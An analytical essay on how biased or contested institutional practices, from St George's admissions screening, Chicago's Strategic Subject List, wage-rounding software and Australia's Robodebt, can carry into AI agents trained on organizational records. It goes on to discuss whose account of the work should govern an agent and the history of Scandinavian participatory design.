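Geoffrey Franglen, who worked at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to score student applications. He wanted to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview, and the school hoped the program would also remove inconsistencies between selectors. He studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program to match. By 1979 its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, as Lowry and Macpherson (1988) reported in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. By 1982 the program did all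 the initial screening.

The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Each year, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants purely because of their sex or race, which could come to 240 people over four years of full use.

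The program encoded the selectors' own account of a promising applicant, and Lowry and Macpherson stress that it introduced no new bias. A correlation above 90% would have looked like success to anyone testing whether the program had learned the job. Joe Collier, one of the two lecturers who eventually reported the school, writes in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong.

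In 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, had warned that the program discriminated, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. An internal memo mentioned the risk that Collier, who was known for his interest in discrimination, might hear of it. Collier, meanwhile, wrote the dean four letters asking how the school chose its students and got one reply, which did not address his concerns.

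In late 1986 Collier happened to walk past Evans's open door while Evans was using the program, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter an applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. The same applicant scored 37 when entered as a non-white woman. Higher scores were worse, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the commission.

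Automation applied the selectors' bias to every applicant, but also made it easy to prove. The same test would not have worked on a human selector, who would have remembered the application and could have given a different reason for each rejection.

Comparing St George's with other schools would have missed the problem. 12% of its students had names that did not sound European, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School, so it looked better than most. The useful comparison is between the admission rates of minority and white applicants, but nobody had the data for it. The commission recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin. It also wanted all staff involved in selection to find out what such a program contained, and no one person to be solely responsible for any stage.

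St George's offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. Discrimination may have continued at schools that had no such program. League tables from the mid-1990s showed that white applicants to some medical schools were nearly three times as likely to get a place as minority applicants with the same exam grades, Times Higher Education reported. Another study found that minority applicants were at a disadvantage at 18 of 27 schools, according to The Independent, though the researchers said racial discrimination was a possible but unproven explanation. In 1998 the government welcomed the medical schools' own steps toward fairer admissions (Hansard, 1998).

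Most of Collier's colleagues shunned him at first, and he received a public apology years later. In 2020 he wrote that the school had never mentioned the episode in its Black History Month events. A team that searched only an organization's current documents for past objections could easily miss a case like this.

### Police records made during unlawful policing

Predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed such software during periods for which investigators or courts had documented corrupt, biased or illegal policing. In nine, records from those periods were available to the software. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

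Their strongest example is Chicago, where the police began using a tool called the Strategic Subject List in 2012. It scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Most of its eight variables were based on arrests, such as how many times a person had been arrested for drugs or violence, and police can arrest someone without proof of a crime.

In the same period, the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois found that many police stops in Chicago were unlawful and that officers disproportionately stopped Black residents. The US Justice Department found a pattern of unconstitutional force. Its investigators had video and other evidence that contradicted officers' written reports, and some of the false reports had led to wrongful arrests and convictions. Fifty-six percent of the city's Black men under 30 had a score on the list.

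The list encoded patrol officers' account of who was dangerous. Patrol officers are frontline workers, like the law firm's coders, whose skill the attorneys overlooked. But frontline workers' records can accurately show how they worked and still describe conduct that an agent should not copy. Managers can also distort their subordinates' records. In one survey, more than a hundred retired New York police captains and higher-ranking officers said that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints.

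Residents and civil liberties groups made most of the documented objections in Chicago. Few people could object to their own scores, because the police kept the list secret until a lawsuit over public records forced its release in 2017. The released data covered 398,684 people and let outsiders check the police's claims about the list. They found that more than a third of those listed had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, and almost 70% of this group had a high risk score. Biased arrests cannot directly explain those scores. The police also never explained how they calculated one of the variables, the trend in a person's criminal activity.

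The list gave officers a new reason to approach people but little advice on what to do next. RAND, a research institute, evaluated an early version and found no reduction in gun violence. In the following year, people on the list were 50% more likely than similar people to have a contact card, the form officers fill out after a street stop. Richardson and colleagues warn that such contacts can create new records that seem to confirm the original prediction.

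Their study shows that tainted records were available, but not how much those records changed the predictions, because police departments and software companies disclosed too little to measure that. Jeffrey Brantingham, a researcher they quote, argues that police should try to detect and correct bias in their data instead of rejecting it out of hand. The software company PredPol took a step in this direction by excluding drug offenses and traffic citations, where officers have the most discretion.

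Removing bad categories works only if someone knows which ones are bad. Between 2005 and 2012, the Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses. Nobody discovered the error until 2015. By then the department was already working with PredPol, although there is no evidence that the software used those records.

In January 2019 a federal judge approved a plan to reform the Chicago police. The city's inspector general later reported that the department had stopped using the list that November. Richardson and colleagues point out that court-ordered reforms rarely deal with the data left over from earlier misconduct. An agent trained years later could still learn from the old records, even if every officer had changed.

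### Software that rounds hours and deducts breaks

A contested practice can also come with the software an employer buys. Tippett, Alexander and Eigen (2017), in *When Timekeeping Software Undermines Compliance*, studied 13 common programs for recording American employees' hours. Many can round clock-in and clock-out times, often to the nearest quarter of an hour.

Suppose a nurse whose shift runs from 9:00 to 5:00 clocks in at 8:54 and out at 5:06. The software rounds these times to 9:00 and 5:00, so she loses 12 minutes' pay if she was working. The rule would also pay her for the full shift if she arrived six minutes late, which makes it look fair, but she will usually arrive early because her employer can discipline her for being late. One employer's instruction manual gave four examples of rounding, and in all four the employee lost time, 43 minutes in total.

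Automatic break deductions shift the cost similarly. The software subtracts half an hour for lunch each day, and a nurse who worked through lunch has to get the time added back. If she forgets to report it, or her supervisor forgets to enter it, the employer keeps her pay for that half hour. An agent that learned from these time cards would find a lunch break on every shift, even when the nurse had worked through it.

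The software encodes the employer's plan for the day, using settings the vendor chose to offer. It also continues the practice of rounding work times, though the original reason for it is gone. Federal rules have allowed rounding since 1961, when payroll clerks would have struggled to add up every minute by hand, which software can do instantly.

Automation also made it easier for supervisors to cut pay without feeling that they were taking it from anyone. On a paper card, a supervisor has to cross out the number the worker wrote and write another. One program let the supervisor approve "all," "some" or "none" of a worker's overtime, although an employer must pay for overtime even if nobody approved it. Tippett and colleagues cite research that people offered three options tend to pick the middle one. They did not measure how supervisors used these programs, so their study is better evidence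 of what the software allowed than of how much pay workers lost.

Workers have objected mainly by going to court. Nextgov's *Digital Time-Tracking Systems Are Draining Worker Pay* (2018) reports that Tippett's later study of 330 lawsuits found three main problems: rounding, automatic deductions and managers' changes to time cards. Lawsuits show that a problem exists, but not how common it is, because many workers never notice the loss or find it too small to sue over.

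Tippett (2018) estimated that rounding and break deductions together could deprive a worker of pay for up to 44 minutes a day, or $1,382 a year. Those figures fit a loss of seven minutes at each end of the shift and a 30-minute break, over 260 days at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. An employer with 1,000 such workers would save almost $1.4 million a year, so the people best placed to notice the problem may have little reason to look for it.

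One law partner who advises employers, quoted in Shea's *6 timekeeping practices that reduce your risk of wage-hour liability*, also thinks automatic deductions "should never have been created." According to Vigilant's *Q&A* (2023), federal rules still allowed rounding in early 2023 if it averaged out to pay for all the hours worked, but rounding was risky under some state laws.

The same software can make underpayment provable if it keeps the exact clock times and the reason for each change. In an example from Tippett and colleagues, an expert in a lawsuit finds that supervisors made thousands of changes, which added an average of ten minutes to each time card. This seems to clear the employer, but separating the changes by reason may show that corrections of missed clock-ins added time while the supervisors' discretionary changes removed it.

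Some programs prevent the problem by letting only the employee change an entry, which the supervisor can then accept or reject. Companies with US defense contracts created the demand for these programs, because military auditors check how an employer protects its time records.

### Robodebt

In Australia, officials replaced a careful manual practice with a simpler one used on a far larger scale. People on some benefits had to report their income every two weeks. For years, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the annual pay that employers reported to the tax office, and used large differences to pick cases for review. In 2015 the government began automating the process under a program later known as Robodebt.

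A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, examined the program. The table draws on its final report, as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

| Step | Manual reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year with the largest differences and strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 differences from three financial years, with more years added later |
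| Checking the file | A compliance officer looked for an explanation | The software compared the figures, usually without an officer |
| Contacting the person | The officer asked about the difference | A letter told the person to explain it online |
| Getting pay details | The officer could require them from the employer | The person had to find them |
| Averaging annual income | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement | Automatic if the person gave no accepted explanation |

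Averaging caused most of the harm. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$500 a fortnight. If benefits start to fall once income passes A$150 a fortnight, the software will calculate that the government overpaid her in every fortnight she was on benefits, even though she reported her income correctly. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the commission, noted on the blog Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

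The officials who designed Robodebt to save money built it on their own account of the work, which treated a person's annual income as evidence of what they had earned in a particular fortnight. Compliance officers had also averaged annual income, but usually after a conversation that showed it was reasonable. An agent that learned from a log of the officers' cases might repeat the officials' mistake, because the log could include the calculation but not the conversation.

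Checking the legal basis should have stopped the program. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that the law required benefits to be based on actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 paper for ministers said the law would need to change. By March 3, the Cabinet proposal said no new law was needed and did not mention averaging.

The omission was partly deliberate. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). One was an official who had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it was preparing the Cabinet submission (*Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, 2026). A team that asks only whether a practice is legal can therefore get a false answer. It should read the legal advice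 itself and check that the advice covers the automated version.

Robodebt harmed people who were poorly placed to defend themselves. The department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months, but under Robodebt it asked about work done up to five years earlier. Designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses, and the department could add a 10% penalty to the debt.

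Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. The department went ahead in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online version, had debts based on averaged income.

Objections to averaging came quickly. The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the responsible minister in December 2016 that it was producing wrong debts. Several tribunal decisions also rejected averaging, but the department kept using it, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Anyone searching for such objections later would need to know that the program had at least four official names. Services Australia, which now runs these payments, lists them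 in its staff guidance.

Staff could do little to make exceptions. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of a system with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action." But because the department applied one method to everyone, it could count the debts that relied on it, and a ruling against the method cast doubt on all of them at once. The Federal Court found the program unlawful in late 2019, and the program ended in 2020. By then it had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

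The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. By June 2026 the program had cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That month a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that in September the government was preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax.

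The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and several would suit an organization about to automate a practice. It called for "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" during a program's design, and for proposals to include any legal advice on the need for new laws. It also recommended giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

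### A lender's models in 2025

These four systems mostly applied rules or scores that people had designed. A more recent case involved models trained on past decisions. The attorney general of Massachusetts alleged that the student-loan company Earnest had trained models for judging loan applications on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its staff, and had not tested whether the models disadvantaged particular groups. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the allegations, and it also agreed to regular testing. No court ruled on the allegations.

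According to the attorney general, one of the company's models also used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Collier's test would have missed this. He could change an applicant's race on the screen because the St George's program had a question about race, but a model can use the college's default rate without any record of race. A lender has to compare outcomes across groups to find such a pattern. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race on student-loan applications, so lenders usually estimate it from names and addresses, much as St George's inferred it from surnames and places of birth.

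## Deciding whose account should govern

Even when a practice passes all of these checks, people can still disagree about how an agent should do the work. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to schedule when patients go home, and nobody has asked the patients about it. The bed managers, who find beds for new patients across the hospital, say that patients leave by 11 a.m. The ward nurses often keep patients who live alone until the afternoon, when a relative or neighbor can meet them.

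People arguing over the agent's instructions would probably mix up three questions. The first is what happens, such as how many patients leave after 11 and why. The second is what should happen, such as whether someone waiting in the emergency department has a stronger claim to the bed than someone about to go home to an empty apartment. The third is who may decide. A bed manager who says "patients leave by 11" could be describing the ward incorrectly, stating a goal or giving an order, and the agent would get the same sentence in each case.

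The usual arguments for following one group's account each answer one of these questions better than the others.

### The manager's claim

In most countries, an employment contract lets the employer direct the work, and employees must follow reasonable and lawful instructions. The employer usually also has to pay if an employee harms someone in the course of the job. If the agent sends a frail patient home too early, her family will probably sue the hospital, no matter whose notes the agent learned from. It seems fair that whoever is held responsible for a decision should be able to make it.

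Managers also know what is happening across departments. A nurse knows which patient would be alone at home, but may not know that six people are waiting for a bed downstairs. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the example of a chain of ten cafés, which would need 45 links to coordinate directly, one for each pair, but only ten if each café dealt only with headquarters. Headquarters can also enforce a plan more easily, because it can shut a café out of the whole network.

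These are good reasons to let managers decide, within the limits of the law and any agreement with the workers, but they give us little reason to trust managers' descriptions of the work. A bed manager sees each ward mostly through its records, and nurses may record a later discharge as 11:00 because the software flags anything after that. Legal responsibility makes managers careful only if they are likely to face consequences for the harm, and workers who lose a few minutes' pay to timekeeping software, for example, rarely sue.

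### Knowledge on the spot

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the best-known argument for leaving decisions to people close to the work. Hayek, an economist, was arguing against central planning of a whole economy. He pointed out that the facts a planner would need exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge scattered among different people. One person knows that a machine is half idle, and another knows that a ship is about to sail half empty. Much of this knowledge is useful only briefly, and it is lost in statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality. A hospital's average discharge time, for instance, doesn't show which patients have a neighbor with a key. Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on such knowledge should go to the "man on the spot."

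In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott makes a similar argument about practical skill, which he calls *mētis*, a Greek word. A captain can cross an ocean by general rules of navigation, but near a port he hands the ship over to a pilot who knows the local currents and sandbanks. Scott does not think all such skill is worth keeping. He observes that people gladly give up the art of scrubbing clothes by hand once they can afford a washing machine.

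Hayek also thought local knowledge was not enough. The person on the spot needs to know how a decision fits with everyone else's, and in a market, prices provide this information. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises, and users economize without knowing why. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) notes that this mechanism depends on competition and property rights. A ward doesn't pay more for its beds when the emergency department fills up, so somebody has to tell the nurses that it is full. Inside an organization, Hayek's argument is as much a reason to give nurses better information as to give them the final say.

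His argument is also mainly about facts. He wrote of people using resources for ends whose importance only they know, which fits a trader spending his own money. But the nurse is weighing one patient's comfort against another's wait, and being there does not tell her how much each should count.

### When AI can copy local knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what remains of Hayek's argument if AI can copy what people on the spot know. Their economic model has a headquarters and two café managers. Each manager chooses how much effort to put into her café, for example into learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. She tries harder if she expects to gain more, and her gain depends partly on how well she would do if she and headquarters fell out.

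The result turns on two numbers. Alpha (α) is the share of her effort's value that a manager could realize without headquarters. Lambda (λ) is how many times more valuable the effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party what it adds on average over every order in which the three could join the business:

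- In half of the orders, the manager joins before headquarters, so only what she can do alone counts.
- In one order out of six, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager.
- In the remaining third, she joins last, and it makes no difference who owns the cafés.

If the manager owns her café, the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is therefore 1/6 + α/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, that part is λ/6, because she has nothing to work with on her own. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. For a manager who could realize 40% of the value alone, λ would have to exceed 2.2. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is sure to be more efficient above this threshold and may be more efficient below it.

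All this assumes that headquarters can run a café without the manager's knowledge. If it can't, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, while the manager still tries harder when she owns it. Local ownership is then always better, as Hayek concluded. Once AI can copy her knowledge, headquarters can have both the café and the knowledge, and who should own the café again depends on λ and α.

Headquarters also has limited attention. In a nine-café version of the model, with α still at 40%, λ has to exceed 4.5 if headquarters can keep track of only three cafés, but only 1.5 if it can keep track of all nine. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise that capacity as well, and so shift control toward the center.

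Mrs. Fields and Walmart are early examples. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, a cookie chain, had a system that told each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that a store manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan." At Walmart, central managers came to decide what each store would stock, using live sales data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growing market share of the largest retailers, but this is weaker evidence, because a company can grow without changing who makes decisions inside it.

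Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move the other way. A franchise's headquarters has much unwritten knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while its local managers often follow a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a large chain and make her less dependent on headquarters. In the hospital, an agent could give bed managers the nurses' knowledge of each patient or show nurses the emergency department queue, so AI's ability to copy local knowledge does not settle who should use it.

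The model has two limitations when applied to the hospital. It measures success by a single total, although the nurses and bed managers disagree about what to count. It also deals with efficiency, while a shift in control affects who can object later. *The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that people keep the power their useful knowledge gives them when it exists only in their heads, and that this power can become concentrated once machines hold the knowledge. If nurses no longer decide when patients leave, they may stop noticing what the agent would need to know next year. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise warn that centralization could weaken people's incentive to develop their skills.

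### What people in subordinate jobs can see

Standpoint theory offers a different reason to listen to people low in an organization. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock, the philosopher of science Sandra Harding and the sociologist Dorothy Smith helped develop it from the 1970s on. They took the Marxist idea that workers can understand capitalism better than owners do and extended it to women. Wylie (2003) states the theory's central claim in *Why Standpoint Matters*, which is that people whom a social system disadvantages may know some things better than the people it favors.

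One argument for this is that subordinates have to understand their superiors' view of the world as well as their own, while superiors usually need only their own. Wylie's example is Blanche, the maid and amateur detective in a novel by Barbara Neely. Her rich employers talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she learns more from their trash and quarrels than the police do. She also checks what she sees with other domestic workers in town.

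A person's position can also affect what they notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives Terri Elliot's example of two people who approach the same building. One sees the entrance, while the other, who uses a wheelchair, sees a stack of stairs with no ramp. Smith's sociology builds on such differences by starting with how insiders understand their lives, instead of sorting them into categories a bureaucracy has already chosen.

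One objection, which Wylie accepts, is that having a low position doesn't make someone right. She points out that workers in Mexico's export factories know in detail how managers get more work out of them, but may have no way to learn why the company moved the plant there from West Virginia. Similarly, a nurse could blame the bed managers for a shortage that began when a nearby nursing home closed. Susan Hekman objected that standpoint theorists had never shown why research that starts from women's lives should be more objective.

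Standpoint theorists reply that a standpoint differs from a position because people have to achieve it together, by comparing their experiences and working out how power affects what each group can know. Harding wrote that it is "not something that anyone can have simply by claiming it." Wylie adds that the resulting claims have to meet ordinary standards, such as fitting the evidence and explaining it well, and that the advantage holds for only some questions.

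The reply answers the objection, but it leaves the theory weaker. If ordinary evidence decides whether a claim is true, the standpoint gives the claim no extra authority. It mostly helps people find questions that others miss. Wylie's case from archaeology fits this reading. Research on gender in the ancient world grew mainly through the work of the first generations of archaeologists in which more than a fifth were women. Nearly half of those who attended the field's first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. They had brought new questions to the field without first achieving a feminist standpoint.

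This is a good reason for an organization to begin its inquiries with the lowest-ranking people involved in the work. The developers at Weave, for example, could have started with the stores' salespeople.

### Workers whom nobody believes or understands

Starting with these workers achieves little if nobody takes them seriously. Disbelief is one of two forms of epistemic injustice that the philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguishes.

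Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to find a speaker less credible (Fricker 2007, *Testimonial Injustice*). In a workplace example from *Epistemic Injustice* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020), male board members reject a colleague's prediction because she is a woman. If she expects this reaction, she may keep the prediction to herself, leaving no record of it. Prejudice about class can have the same effect (Chowdhury 2024, *Epistemic Injustice of what?*). Fricker excludes honest mistakes, such as when a listener discounts an expert's opinion because a website listed him under the wrong department.

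This definition can be hard to apply, as a British scandal shows. The Post Office wrongly accused more than 700 branch operators of theft and fraud because its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing. According to the University of Bath's *Victims of UK Post Office IT scandal faced four main barriers*, managers told operators who questioned the software that nobody else was having such problems, and denied them the data they needed to defend themselves. A judge eventually found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls, as the Economics Observatory's *Trust and technology* reports.

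The branch operators got less credibility than they deserved. But the Bath researchers put much of the blame on managers' belief that the technology was infallible, a prejudice in favor of the computer. If managers would have disbelieved anyone who contradicted the computer, training them to respect branch operators would not have been enough. They would also have needed a rule that its figures were open to challenge. Without such a rule, an agent that learned from the Post Office's accounts would have learned that the branch operators were thieves.

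The other form, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when someone cannot make an important experience understood, largely because their group has had too little part in creating the concepts people use. Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, retells Fricker's main example. Carmita Wood was an administrative assistant in a physics laboratory at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly touched her. The stress gave her chronic pain, the university turned down her request for a transfer, and in 1974 she quit. When she applied for unemployment benefits and an official asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and the state refused her claim. The next year she met with women who had all had similar experiences, and together they coined the term "sexual harassment."

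Fricker thought that Wood also lacked the means to understand her own experience. Clanchy and others doubt this, since Wood knew enough to seek help from a feminist group. The failure was in communication between her and the official. An agent that learned from the state's files would have found that people who leave a job for personal reasons do not qualify for unemployment benefits, and no amount of similar data would have corrected that mistake.

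Fricker's remedy for testimonial injustice is for listeners to give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence warrants, so the nurses have a right to a fair hearing, not to automatic agreement. Clanchy suggests that it is sometimes better to remove the need to explain. With a basic income, Wood would not have needed the official to understand her. Similarly, a hospital could let nurses delay a discharge by a few hours without picking a reason from a menu. They would not have to describe a patient's situation in words that don't fit, but the agent would have no reasons to learn from.

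### Agreements and the people outside them

Suppose the hospital and its nurses agree that patients who live alone may stay until 2 p.m. and everyone else must leave by 11 a.m. This differs from both what the bed managers wanted and what the nurses had been doing, and no evidence could show that 2 p.m. is the correct hour. The agreement can still bind both sides, because each gave something up for it and each now relies on the other to keep it. The bed managers, for example, will promise those beds to new patients from 2 p.m. Labor arbitrators enforce some unwritten past practices on similar grounds.

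A jointly made rule therefore has an authority that neither side's description has. It establishes who may decide, since neither side may change it alone. The rule has less authority if one side had no real choice about accepting it, or if both sides were wrong about the facts. It should also lose authority if patients turn out to need much longer than anyone assumed.

Agreement within an organization cannot settle the claims of people who had no part in it. Patients have a claim to a safe discharge even if they don't know how the ward works, and a customer at a refund desk keeps her legal rights whatever the clerks and managers have agreed. The selectors at St George's broadly agreed about which applicants were promising, but that gave them no right to discriminate. Outsiders may also know things that nobody inside does, such as how many stairs a patient with a broken hip has to climb to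 reach her apartment.

Organizations often hear little from these people. *Webs within webs*, an analysis of more than 250 official web pages about how to complain about health care, argues that organizations can make people's rights harder to understand by displaying superior knowledge. It adds that such pages can discourage people from speaking at all. Instead of waiting for complaints, the hospital could phone a sample of patients a week after discharge and let a patient representative challenge the agent's rules before they take effect.

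### From what people do to what they should do

The philosopher David Hume observed that writers often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Nurses keep some patients until the afternoon, but that doesn't show that they should. That conclusion needs another premise, perhaps that nobody should go home weak to an empty apartment. The manual has the same gap, since 11 a.m. isn't a good time just because the hospital wrote it down.

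When developers train an agent on past discharges, they take this step without having to put the missing premise into words or defend it.

A practice can still be evidence of a reason that nobody wrote down. Perhaps the nurses began keeping these patients after several of them fell at home and came back with fractures. Newer nurses may have copied the habit without hearing about the falls. An agent that enforced the 11 o'clock rule would then bring back a problem the ward had solved.

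A practice is better evidence of what works when the people who follow it would find out if it were wrong. The ward nurses would see a patient who fell and returned, and they could change what they do. The selectors at St George's never saw how the applicants they rejected would have done as students, so they could keep a bad habit for years. It also matters who bears the consequences of a failure. Clerks who have to correct a bad payment have more reason to drop a careless routine than officials whose errors leave someone else in debt.

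### A rule for handling conflicts

When two accounts conflict, these arguments suggest finding out which question people disagree about, because different questions should be settled in different ways.

| Disagreement | How to settle it | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | By evidence, whatever anyone's rank. Ask the people who do the work first, and keep their description unless a check contradicts it. | Compare the recorded discharge times with when patients actually leave, and ask the nurses about the late ones. |
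| What should happen | By reasons that take account of everyone who bears the cost, including outsiders. Custom and the manual are evidence, not proof. | Weigh falls and readmissions against the harm to people waiting for beds. |
| Who may decide | By law, agreements and the organization's own assignment of authority. Whoever decides has to accept the established facts and record the reasons. | A named manager decides, within the agreement with the nurses and the rules on safe discharge. |

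If a disagreement is still open when the agent has to act, the agent should pass the case to the person with authority rather than pick the account that appears most often in its sources.

Under this rule, unless an agreement or the safety rules forbade it, the manager could decide that everyone must leave by 11, but she could not tell the agent to assume that everyone does. The agent would need the real times to predict when beds will be free, and the official time to remind staff of the target. If a developer put both into one instruction, the agent would promise beds that still had patients in them.

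The strongest objection is that nobody can separate the questions this neatly, because people have to choose their words before they can establish any facts. A patient might count as "ready to leave" when the doctor signs the form, or only when somebody is at home to let her in. The nurses cause hundreds of delays a year by the first definition and hardly any by the second, and counting more carefully would not resolve the difference. The manager with authority over the agent would probably choose the definition, and the nurses would then have to report their facts in her terms, as Wood had to do with the benefits official. The manager could also end a dispute by declaring that it was really about who may decide.

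The hospital can answer part of this objection by treating a disputed definition as a question about what should happen. The manager would then have to give a reason for her definition, and the agent could record both times so that anyone could see how much depends on the choice. But the manager would still choose the definition. The developers at Weave understood the store managers well and still left their account out. A nurse in that position would need some power over the agent's design, which she does not get from having the questions sorted correctly.

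## Giving workers a part in the design

The nurses could gain that power by taking part in the agent's design while the hospital can still change it. In the tradition of participatory design, the people who will use a system help decide what it does. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, repeat three reasons for it that two other researchers gave in 1977. Designers learn more about the work, users know what to expect and resist less, and members of an organization get a say in decisions that affect them. A company can pursue the first two without giving up any control, but the third requires it to let workers argue for a view that managers reject and sometimes to adopt that view.

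### The Norwegian metalworkers

In 1970 the annual meeting of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the largest union in Norway, called for a study of the computer systems that employers were introducing. Norwegian unions and employers had often run research projects together. Nygaard and Bergo wrote in *The Trade Unions* (1975) that this was the first major project a union ran without employers. Kristen Nygaard was a mathematician and computer scientist who had once worked for Norway's defense research agency.

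The project ran from January 1971 to the first half of 1973. Union members studied the planning and computer systems at their own workplaces, and the union based its national policy on what they learned. The project led to textbooks, vocational courses and technology agreements with employers, but it did not produce any software.

A union agreement could give workers a voice when a new system arrived, but by then the manufacturer had already decided most of what the system could do. Similar projects in Sweden and Denmark later in the 1970s ran into the same problem, so some researchers and unions decided to design systems themselves.

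### UTOPIA and the graphic workers

UTOPIA, which began in 1981, brought computer scientists together with printers, typographers and other skilled newspaper workers. Computers were taking over page layout, and many graphic workers in the United States and Britain had lost their jobs. According to *Designing Democracy* (Lundin 2011), about fifteen people took part, and the unions involved represented about 120,000 workers in five Nordic countries.

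The researchers first described the work in formal diagrams, which the graphic workers found too abstract to discuss. They then built mock-ups, using boxes for a laser printer and a mouse and large paper drawings for the screen. A worker could act out laying out a page and show a skill without having to explain it. The researchers called this "design-by-doing."

In 1983 the UTOPIA project published requirements for new newspaper technology, and unions used them in bargaining. Liber, a state-owned Swedish company, built a pilot system based mainly on the project's specification, and several newspapers tested it. Liber ran short of money before it could finish a commercial product. Bødker and Ehn write in *Co-operative Design* that the project's methods of cheap mock-ups and early sessions with users have greatly influenced software design, though both worked on UTOPIA and may overstate its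 influence.

Lundin also cites a 1990 observation that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations far more often than British and American workers. The pilot system cannot explain this, because it never reached the market. The published requirements may have helped, but so may the general strength of Swedish unions.

UTOPIA also served some workers better than others. Women known as perforator typists retyped articles that journalists had written on typewriters, a job that would disappear once journalists had computers. Two researchers argued that the typists could benefit from the new technology if they took over some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of this idea in the work agreements UTOPIA approved. They concluded that the project had supported graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men.

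A union could fairly reply that its job is to protect its members. But that means an organization cannot treat one union's design as if it came from all the workers.

### Florence and the nurses

The Florence project, from 1984 to 1987, set out to build computer systems from nurses' own professional language and skills. Its researchers chose nursing partly because most nurses were women and the earlier union projects had concentrated on male trades. The researchers learned about nursing while the nurses learned about computers, since neither group could otherwise judge the other's proposals. The researchers worked with at least two hospital wards to avoid copying the habits of one workplace. Doctors and nursing assistants joined the project group because the systems would affect them too.

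Florence produced two prototypes and a small pilot system that the hospital kept using after the project ended. Bjerknes and Bratteteig report in *The memoirs of two survivors* that nurses at the last evaluation meeting found the system useful but could not fully explain why. This fits what Polanyi wrote about tacit knowledge, but it makes the benefit hard to check.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who worked on Florence, criticized the project for concentrating on local needs and assuming that the workers' interests did not conflict. The system would have been more useful if it had exchanged data with the hospital's other computers. An agent for scheduling discharges could fail in the same way if nurses on one ward wrote its instructions without the bed managers.

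### What the projects relied on

The Scandinavian projects had unusual support. Employers paid a tax on wages that funded the Swedish Center for Working Life, which housed UTOPIA's laboratory. New laws in Norway and Sweden had given workers a right to take part in decisions. One newspaper that cooperated with UTOPIA belonged to the political side of the labor movement, and another to its own staff. Lundin doubts that the project would have happened without the government agencies behind it.

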